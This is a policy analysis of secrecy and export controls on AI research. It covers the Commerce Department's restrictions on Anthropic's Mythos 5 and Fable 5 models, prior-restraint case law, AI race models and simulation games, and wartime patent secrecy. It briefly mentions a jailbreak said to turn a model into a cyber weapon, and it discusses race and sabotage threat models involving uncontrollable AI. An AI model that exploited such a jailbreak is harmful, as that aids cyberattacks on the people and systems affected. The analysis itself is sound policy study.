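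David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that it made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Each side had an interest in being believed, and neither published enough for outsiders to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

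Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The 2018 Act allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's regulations also allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the letter badly because it concerns a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to people from every country, including allies such as Canada and Britain.

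It was also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything when it let a foreigner use a model. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of those people might be the ones needed to fix the jailbreak.
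- **The answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking software. This could justify blocking certain answers. It would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the very point in dispute.
- **Access to the model.** The letter restricted this, but it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

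The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of remote access in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Its export bureau said that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if the user received neither the technology nor the program's human-readable source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. The law firm Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the law did not already cover remote access.

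Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access could amount to handing over the technology, because foreign laboratories can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, in a form that only machines can easily read, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model an export.

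The essay calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess which rules it relied on, so the essay's closer reading is the better guide.

Courts had little time to rule on the order. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Three days later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he now allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. The exemption did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business'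 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which left the lawsuit with little to challenge. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the department's decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already warned the department by letter that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers, with consequences for the whole American AI industry.

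Even a legally doubtful order can be effective for a while. Anthropic disabled its best products within hours, without waiting for a court, because defying the government would have risked prosecution. But the letter restricted access to two named models, whereas a secrecy order would restrict disclosure of research. Anthropic made the letter public the same day, and the exemption for published information would still have let its researchers write openly about how they trained the models.

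The America First Policy Institute found another gap, which is that AI companies use new models internally for weeks or months before outsiders hear of them. The institute estimates that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Because the letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, foreign employees could have kept using a better successor, and the institute cites reports that one finished training in late June. Officials cannot control a model they do not know about, so the first of the five claims fails for undisclosed models, where secrecy would be most valuable. The institute proposes requiring companies to tell the government about a new model as soon as it surpasses their existing best.

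### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country.

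The bans include the core technology of large AI models trained on the state's most sensitive data. They also cover AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that serve national defence, central government work or vital information systems. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who attribute the changes to China's progress. They say the country used to import most of its technology and now has some worth protecting.

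Under China's draft rules, a company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners send questions to a model that stays in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lutnick's June letter did nearly the reverse, restricting foreigners' access to models whose weights had never left Anthropic. The Chinese approach makes sense if the main worry is that rivals will copy a model, while Lutnick's makes more sense if the worry is that they will use it to attack.

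The two governments take the same approach to published work. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The reasons are probably practical rather than based on free speech law, because Chinese courts would not stop the government from banning publication. Published work cannot be recalled, and Chinese companies have won many users abroad by giving their models away.

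### Prior restraint and the courts

In the United States, an order not to publish research must also comply with the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A *prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before it takes place, as opposed to punishment afterwards. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, because readers cannot see what the government has suppressed and so cannot judge whether it was right to suppress it.

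The presumption has exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on a scandal-mongering newspaper but accepted that a government could stop the press from revealing the sailing dates of troopships. Those dates are pure status information, which an enemy can use at once and which no longer needs to be secret after the ship arrives.

The usual test for blocking publication comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. In its own opinion, only a few paragraphs long, the Court said that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lower courts and scholars have since relied on Stewart's wording, but the Supreme Court could adopt a looser test without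 formally overruling the decision.

A court has applied this test to born-secret information only once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees and read public documents to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. He had no access to classified papers. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish his article as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. It conceded that much of the science was public, but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together.

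Judge Robert Warren ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the article while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which would end free speech too. The order held for about six months. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

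The case helps advocates of secrecy because a court did stop a private magazine from publishing information assembled largely from public sources. But it is a weak precedent, because no higher court ruled on the order and because the order failed in practice. It bound one magazine and not the other people who had worked out the same thing. The second of the five claims, that the order stops the release, was true for half a year.

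*Bernstein v. Department of State* had the opposite outcome. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. At the time, the government classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, so he needed a licence to publish the program or discuss it at conferences with foreigners present. He argued that the source code explained his ideas to other mathematicians and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint.

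A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled in his favour, though it did not extend this protection to object code, the compiled version that only a machine can easily read. The full appeals court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never considered the matter. Like *Progressive*, *Bernstein* is therefore persuasive but not binding.

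### Whether classifying AI research would survive

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that a law classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them, read them and teach them to one another. They think it probably does not protect model weights, because people don't use these billions of numbers to explain ideas to one another. In this respect, weights resemble the object code that the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling.

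On this view, the government could more easily restrict the release of a model than the publication of a paper about how to build one. A licensing system for models might count only as an administrative prior restraint. Courts tolerate these if the rules are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no clear standard, so it would be a poor basis for such a system. A ban on publishing research would have to meet the much harder test from the Pentagon Papers case.

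In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government lacked evidence of harm from AI as strong as its evidence about nuclear weapons. The evidence is stronger now. By June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, public reports described Anthropic's models as able to find previously unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them. A judge might well accept that publishing a method for breaking into hospital computers would do direct and immediate harm.

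Holding back a rival state is a harder reason to defend. If the Ohio company published a cheaper training method, Chinese engineers would still have to read it, adapt it and train a model with it, and the Chinese military would have to find a use for the model and deploy it. The damage might be serious, but it would not be direct or immediate, and the government would have to prove each step, any of which its opponents could dispute.

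Mark and Scher also argue that the government cannot classify AI research without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Restricting research in an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024 would surely qualify. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of the law.

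Existing emergency laws do not supply the power to keep AI research secret. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first and to hand over information, but its purpose is to secure supplies, not suppress knowledge. The main sanctions law expressly exempts "informational materials" from control, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

Even with a new law, an agency might make rules too slowly. Ordinary rule-making involves a review of up to 90 days, a public comment period that normally lasts one or two months, and a second review of up to 90 days. AI methods can change considerably in that time. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. The agency might also be able to use existing exceptions for military and foreign affairs and for emergencies.

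The best objection to their conclusion is that it treats too much AI research as speech. Since *Bernstein*, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, even if it also expresses ideas. They have allowed limits on programs that break copy protection and on files for making guns with 3D printers, and one court upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. Much AI research now takes the form of working code. If Congress restricted code and detailed recipes because of what they do, judges might ask only whether the rule substantially served an important government interest, and the government would not have to prove imminent disaster.

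*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) strengthens the legal case for secrecy orders on AI research. An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help, even though the ban restricted speech and the government had not shown that an attack was near. The Court accepted the government's prediction that the training could free up resources for violence. A government could similarly predict that published AI research would help a rival's army.

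Under these cases, courts would probably uphold a restriction on releasing weights or working software. The cases give the government less support for stopping a scientist from explaining a training method in plain English. The law in *Holder* banned help coordinated with listed groups and left people free to speak independently, whereas classification would stop a researcher from telling anyone. The government's legal position is therefore weakest for training methods, which are also the easiest know-how to pass on.

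The table compares how far each American power reaches.

| Power | Whose work | Training methods | Model weights | Status information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants | If described in the application | Unclear | Very little |
| Classification by executive order | The government and its contractors | If the government owns or controls them | If the government owns or controls them | Yes, on government projects |
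| Contracts and clearances | People who sign | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers who volunteer | No | No | Only the government's tests and findings |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone | No, apart from nuclear weapons data | Possibly, if they contain nuclear secrets | Only on nuclear weapons |
| Export controls | Anyone | If controlled and unpublished | If controlled and unpublished | Very little |

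## What formal models and simulation games predict

Even a lawful secrecy order fails unless it changes what the rival state can do or chooses to do. Researchers have tried to predict such changes with mathematical models of technology races and with role-playing games. Most of the models deal with the risk of a disaster that harms everyone, such as the release of an AI system that nobody can control, but they are also relevant to the separate question of whether secrecy hurts a rival more than the state that imposes it.

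### A race between two teams

The simplest model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
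- The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

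Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Both teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth *s*, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, so it loses 0.005. The gain equals the loss when *s* is 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 1/2.

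Suppose everyone knows that the two teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.4, and the other team could win with a safety level of 0.05 and a score of 0.45. At full enmity, the weaker team has nothing to lose by trying. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3, which equals its lead and is the highest level at which a rival with no safety at all cannot overtake it. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the leader's safety level averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster averages 2/3.

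The risk is lower when nobody knows how far any project has got, including their own, which seems to favour hiding that information. However, a secrecy order can hide a project's progress only from rivals, since the project's own staff still know.

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the probability of disaster is again 2/3. In this example, hiding status information from the rival makes no difference to the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading developers are much less ignorant of theirs.

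Other settings give different results. The table below applies the paper's formulas to two teams and shows the probability of disaster.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When µ is higher, skill matters more than cutting corners, and hiding status information does reduce the risk between bitter enemies. A strong team that cannot see its rival assumes it is probably ahead and takes precautions, so the danger comes mainly from races in which both teams are weak. If the teams can see each other, the danger comes from close races, which are more common than races between two weak teams.

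Secrecy makes things worse in the last row, where the teams dislike each other less. A team that knows it is well behind will let a tolerable rival win, but secrecy keeps it from knowing how far behind it is.

The more capable team wins in every version of this model. Hiding status information changes how carefully the teams work but not which one wins, so it would not help a government hold back its rival.

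Denying a rival know-how works differently because it changes the capabilities themselves. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and a secrecy order on its methods reduces the weaker team's from 0.5 to 0.3. If both capabilities are public, the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.5 and the probability of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. But if the order also slows the leader's own researchers and reduces its capability to 0.6, the lead is back to 0.3 and the order has achieved nothing. If the leader's capability falls further, the order helps the rival.

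The leader must also know how large its lead is. If it cannot see its rival's progress, it has no reason to slow down when the rival falls further behind.

### When luck decides part of the race

The highest score always wins in that model, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a quantity they call *decisiveness*, or *m*. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

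e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Suppose one state's score is higher by 0.1. If *m* is 1, it wins about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. If *m* is 6, it wins about 65% of the time, and if *m* is 50, about 99%.

High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. It also determines whether the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities. This knowledge can reduce the danger if states learn that they are far apart, but increase it if they learn that they are close. In the paper's main simulation, with high enmity, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

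Hiding how far each side has progressed tends to lower the risk late in a race, when both sides know what they have to do and small leads matter, but to raise it early on, when nobody knows which approach will work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of secrecy backfiring. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet secrecy stopped the Americans from checking the boast. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles of its own. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, which left the Soviet Union much further behind.

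Secrecy can also keep a rival complacent, as it did before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given its own a low priority. Once Sputnik was in orbit, President Eisenhower made the American programme urgent, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

The paper uses South Africa's nuclear programme as its example of secrecy that prevented a race. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build any. The paper treats this as a case of a small gap being concealed, but the example fits poorly because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads. It is better evidence that a state can avoid provoking others by keeping its weapons secret. The paper's cases were all chosen to match the theory,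 so they show that its mechanisms are possible but not how often they operate.

Models also differ on whether a wider lead is safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, which supports denying it know-how. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that earlier work by Stafford and co-authors found more risk with a larger gap when enmity is high. This is probably because a desperate laggard will gamble on a technology it does not understand. Advocates of secrecy against China usually describe the rivalry as intense, the condition under which this model supports them least.

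The leading state might do better to trade some of its know-how than to keep it all secret. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, because both lose if the pact collapses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since countries without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. A government that classified all its AI research would have nothing to offer in such a deal.

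### Which information to keep secret

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separately considers the different kinds of information an AI project produces. He asks what would be best for the world rather than for one country, but his distinctions also help show what a secrecy order should cover.

Publishing science and source code spreads useful techniques and probably speeds up research, but Bostrom worries about its effect on the final stage of a race to superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to design and test a way to control it. In a close race, it would lose its lead if it waited, or if it used a safe version that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

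This is a good argument for denying rivals know-how, but only know-how that is still scarce when the race reaches that stage. Bostrom thinks research published long before then does little harm, because it would have spread anyway. A developer could publish now and stop later, but then nobody could rely on its promise to share the benefits.

He considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers can easily fool themselves about safety, because they constantly get evidence of how well a system performs but may get little evidence of its dangers until something goes wrong. Outside researchers can correct this bias. They may also care more about safety, because they do not profit from the product.

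A secrecy order that covered safety research would therefore make the issuing state's own AI more dangerous and leave the rival without methods that everyone would want it to use. In a second version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's experiments cause disasters too. Every state then invests less in safety because its own precautions protect it less, so keeping safety methods from a rival is a bad idea in this kind of race.

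Safety research is hard to exempt from a secrecy order. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer, but it is also more useful to an army. A paper on how to build such a model would often offer both benefits, so an official would struggle to release one and withhold the other.

According to Bostrom, openness about what AI systems can do gives governments and the public time to prepare and lets governments see when they need to step in, but it may also intensify the race. He is more favourable to openness about goals, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to cut corners.

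He also points out that a laboratory under a secrecy order would find it harder to hire AI researchers, who like to publish because it builds their reputations. The ablest young researchers have the most to gain from publishing, and some of them might go to a laboratory in another country.

### Hiding a capability or showing it

States have long had to decide whether to hide new weapons or show them. A hidden weapon does not prompt rivals to compete or develop countermeasures, but it cannot deter them. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the first American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, in 1952 and 1953, as examples of showing a weapon to deter a rival. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, operated in closed cities that most maps did not show.

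Earlier models suggest that weak states have the most reason to hide their capabilities. Andrew Kydd found that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in private to bargain for better terms. Meirowitz and Sartori found that states prefer to keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely. A government may therefore gain from secrecy on average and still face a greater risk of catastrophe.

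The main objection to hiding the status of AI research is that a rival will assume the worst. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one side sees as a reasonable precaution looks to the other like aggression. Even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists may understand the same uncertainty differently. A secrecy order would make these misunderstandings worse, because the scientists best able to correct a false rumour could not discuss the work.

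Secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach. A state will not promise to stop building a dangerous system if it suspects its rival is building one in secret. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, although their main result favours ignorance. Their model leaves out negotiation, so it cannot show whether the benefit of ignorance outweighs the loss of a possible treaty.

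A secrecy order might not alarm rivals much. They do not always assume the worst, and the United States underestimated the Soviet Union before Sputnik. An order could also protect training methods while officials spoke openly about a project's progress and purpose. And a very large AI project may be impossible to hide, as the Harrises concede about its electricity use. In that case, the order would cause less alarm, but it would also conceal little about the project's status.

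### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Visibility matters even more for this kind of deterrence, because a state that successfully hid a dangerous project would escape the threat. Spies can supply some of the needed information, and openness and inspections can supply more.

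Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives unreliable information about a weaker state's weapons programme. In the model, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. A secrecy order would hide status information such as an AI project's expected completion date. A rival that guessed too early a date might then attack a project that was still years from success.

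Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that observing it is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Elsewhere he recommends making the most dangerous models state secrets, which would make observation harder still.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI has no equivalent, since an ordinary training run and the start of a bid for dominance may look the same from outside. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that sabotage might not stop a project for long. If so, a threat of sabotage would not be very credible.

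In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It argues that states would be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy, so the sensible course is to make that temptation less dangerous. This is a good answer to people who dislike the idea of sabotage, but it does not solve the problem of visibility. It also gives a government another reason to avoid blanket secrecy, because if rivals are going to consider sabotage anyway, it is safer for them to know which projects are harmless.

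Secrecy can protect a small project in an unmarked building from sabotage, because a rival cannot find it. A project that needs enormous data centres is more likely to end up in the worst position, where the rival can find the buildings but cannot tell what is happening inside them.

### What happened in simulation games

In a role-playing game, people can lie, steal and change their minds, whereas a formal model includes only the choices built into it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest record of such games on AI. It covers 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

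Players usually form four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among different AI technologies, without knowing what the others are choosing. A team may keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice. The game leads towards AI powerful enough to transform society as much as the industrial revolution did.

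Secrets rarely stayed safe in the simulation games. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events, and players often discovered only near the end that a rival had taken their work. A secret project's success often depended on whether its team could hack others or defend itself. Late in the game, one alliance often had better research while the other had better hackers. Thefts sometimes succeeded even when a company and its government combined their defences.

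These results count against the second of the five claims, that a secrecy order stops the release. The games suggest that a state should secure its laboratories before relying on such orders, as the Harrises also argue.

Openness also had drawbacks. When all research was public, the companies almost always fell into a race. Sometimes a government learned from published research that a rival was about to finish and attacked to stop it, though in other games it learned this by spying. The facilitators also found that building up hacking power could be more destabilising than building up conventional forces. They suggest this may be because players could hide the former but not the latter.

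Secrecy damaged agreements, as critics of hidden projects predict. In a few games, teams agreed to a treaty to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly. The facilitator then sometimes asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Secrecy also hurt safety research. Teams could finish the game with very different levels of knowledge about safety, partly because some had kept their findings private to avoid revealing how their systems worked.

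Bostrom's argument for a long lead assumes that the leader would use the extra time to make its system safe. The simulation games gave this assumption little support. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay. No team delayed over imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about the risks and some worked on them professionally.

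The evidence has serious limits. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran the sessions, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also shared lessons with each other as they went along, so their impressions were not independent.

Most players came from Europe and North America, and they tended to be young, well educated and already interested in AI. Their portrayal of the Chinese government is better evidence of how such people imagine China than of what Chinese officials would do. The rules also affected the findings by making theft an obvious move, since the designers gave every team a "cyber power" score and included hacking tools among the technologies. Nobody ran matching games with and without secrecy orders, so the results cannot show how much difference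 an order would make.

### Applying the models to AI

To use the race models, an official would need to know how decisive the AI race is, how hostile the two states are and how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Nobody has measured any of these. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is probably high when governments expect rapid progress. In 2023 they cited experts who gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every job by 2060, and they warned against hype. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied. By their reasoning, this strengthens the case for hiding status information, but it also means the race is more dangerous whether or not states hide it.

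In both race models, each team's capability is fixed before the race begins. A secrecy order is meant to change those capabilities, and it may lower them on both sides. The size of each loss has to be estimated from evidence outside the models, such as what happened when wars cut scientists off from foreign research.

The models also assume a single winner, but in Intelligence Rising several teams often reached the most powerful AI on the same final turn. Armies will also adopt many AI systems over many years, most of which could not cause a global disaster. The models are little help in deciding whether to keep secret, for example, a better way of finding vehicles in radar images, since neither side would win or lose everything because of it.

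The models can disprove general rules, since one consistent counterexample is enough to refute a claim that either secrecy or openness always calms a race. An official who defends a secrecy order by appeal to such a rule therefore still has to explain why it holds for the particular rival, technology and stage of the race.

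## What happened when governments cut off scientific information in wartime

The race models don't specify how much a secrecy order would weaken each side. Economists have tried to measure such losses with *natural experiments*, in this case historical events that cut off information for some people but not others. The closest match to an AI secrecy order is the American patent secrecy programme of the Second World War, which barred thousands of inventors from disclosing their work and then lifted the restrictions on almost all of them on a single day. It mainly shows how much secrecy harms the country that imposes it. The First World War, when scientists lost touch with research in enemy countries, gives a better idea of the harm to people who are cut off from information.

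### The American programme of 1940–45

In July 1940, soon after the fall of France, Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross reconstructed the programme from government archives.

Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to a wartime office, where staff from four agencies read them. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention directly affected the war effort and whether the application could help the enemy. Any one agency could have a secrecy order imposed, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in force. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer the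 invention to the government and ask for payment.

The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent filings. Between 2005 and 2015, it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. The wartime orders were concentrated in a few fields. More than 60% of the filings on radar and on synthetic rubber and resins became secret in the peak year for each field.

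When the war ended, officials lifted nearly all the orders at once, effective November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Someone who applied for a patent in 1940 could therefore have waited five years to talk about the invention, while someone who applied in early 1945 waited only months. The length of the wait had little to do with the invention itself, so researchers can compare long and short secrecy fairly cleanly.

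Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, about three-quarters of the total. By 1979, 6,353 of these had become patents. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project because the mass release did not apply to them. He compared the secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, and also with 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but decided not to restrict. The second group is a useful comparison because somebody had thought those inventions sensitive too.

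### What the orders did to the firms that received them

Gross first asked whether firms kept patenting in the fields where they had received secrecy orders. For each firm and field, he calculated the share of wartime applications that became secret, then compared the firm's patenting before and after the war. The table gives the estimated fall, in percentage points, in a firm's chance of filing any patent in a field if all its wartime applications there had become secret, compared with if none had.

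| Period | All firms | Firms without wartime research contracts | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| 1951–55 | 30 | 38 | 65 |
| 1956–60 | 25 | 26 | 40 |

Firms with contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most of the US government's wartime research, showed no detectable decline. Small firms, those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, did worst. The decline came mainly from firms that had most of their patent applications made secret, so a firm with one secrecy order among many applications probably changed little.

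These firms may have stopped inventing in the affected fields, or they may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks many did cut back on inventing. Large firms can switch to trade secrets more easily, so if switching were the whole explanation, they should have changed their behaviour most.

Small numbers could exaggerate the effect, however. A firm with only one wartime application in a field has a secrecy rate of either 0% or 100%, and a firm that files so rarely might have filed nothing after the war anyway. Demand for military technology also collapsed in 1945. The direction of the result is believable, but the 67-point figure for small firms is less so.

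Secrecy orders also seem to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Forty-five of the terms came from secret patents.

| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Terms from other patents (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
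| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

By the mid-1950s the two groups of terms were about equally likely to appear, which suggests a delay of a few years and no permanent loss. But this finding depends on a handful of words, because at the rate for ordinary terms, only four or five of the 45 would have appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues. Most of the terms also came from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy those inventions, rather than unable to sell its own.

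### What the orders did to later inventions

A secrecy order can also hold back people who never received one, because they cannot build on an invention they have not heard of. Patents cite the earlier inventions they resemble, so Gross used citations to measure how much later work built on each patent.

Because officials had picked out important inventions to keep secret, he could not measure the effect of secrecy simply by comparing secret patents with ordinary ones. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. He therefore looked at whether secret patents did better, relative to ordinary ones, when the secrecy was short. Secrecy orders delayed patents by about two and a half years on average for applications from 1940 and 1941, but added almost no delay for applications from 1945.

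Among patents whose owners had no OSRD contract, shorter secrecy did go with more follow-on work. Relative to ordinary patents, the chance that a secret patent was ever cited was about 13 percentage points higher for 1945 applications than for 1940 ones, which stayed secret longer. Patents that officials had reviewed but left unrestricted showed no such trend, so a change in the kind of invention under review is a less likely explanation.

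The gap was largest among inventions made three or four years after the original application, then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the ideas were not permanently lost.

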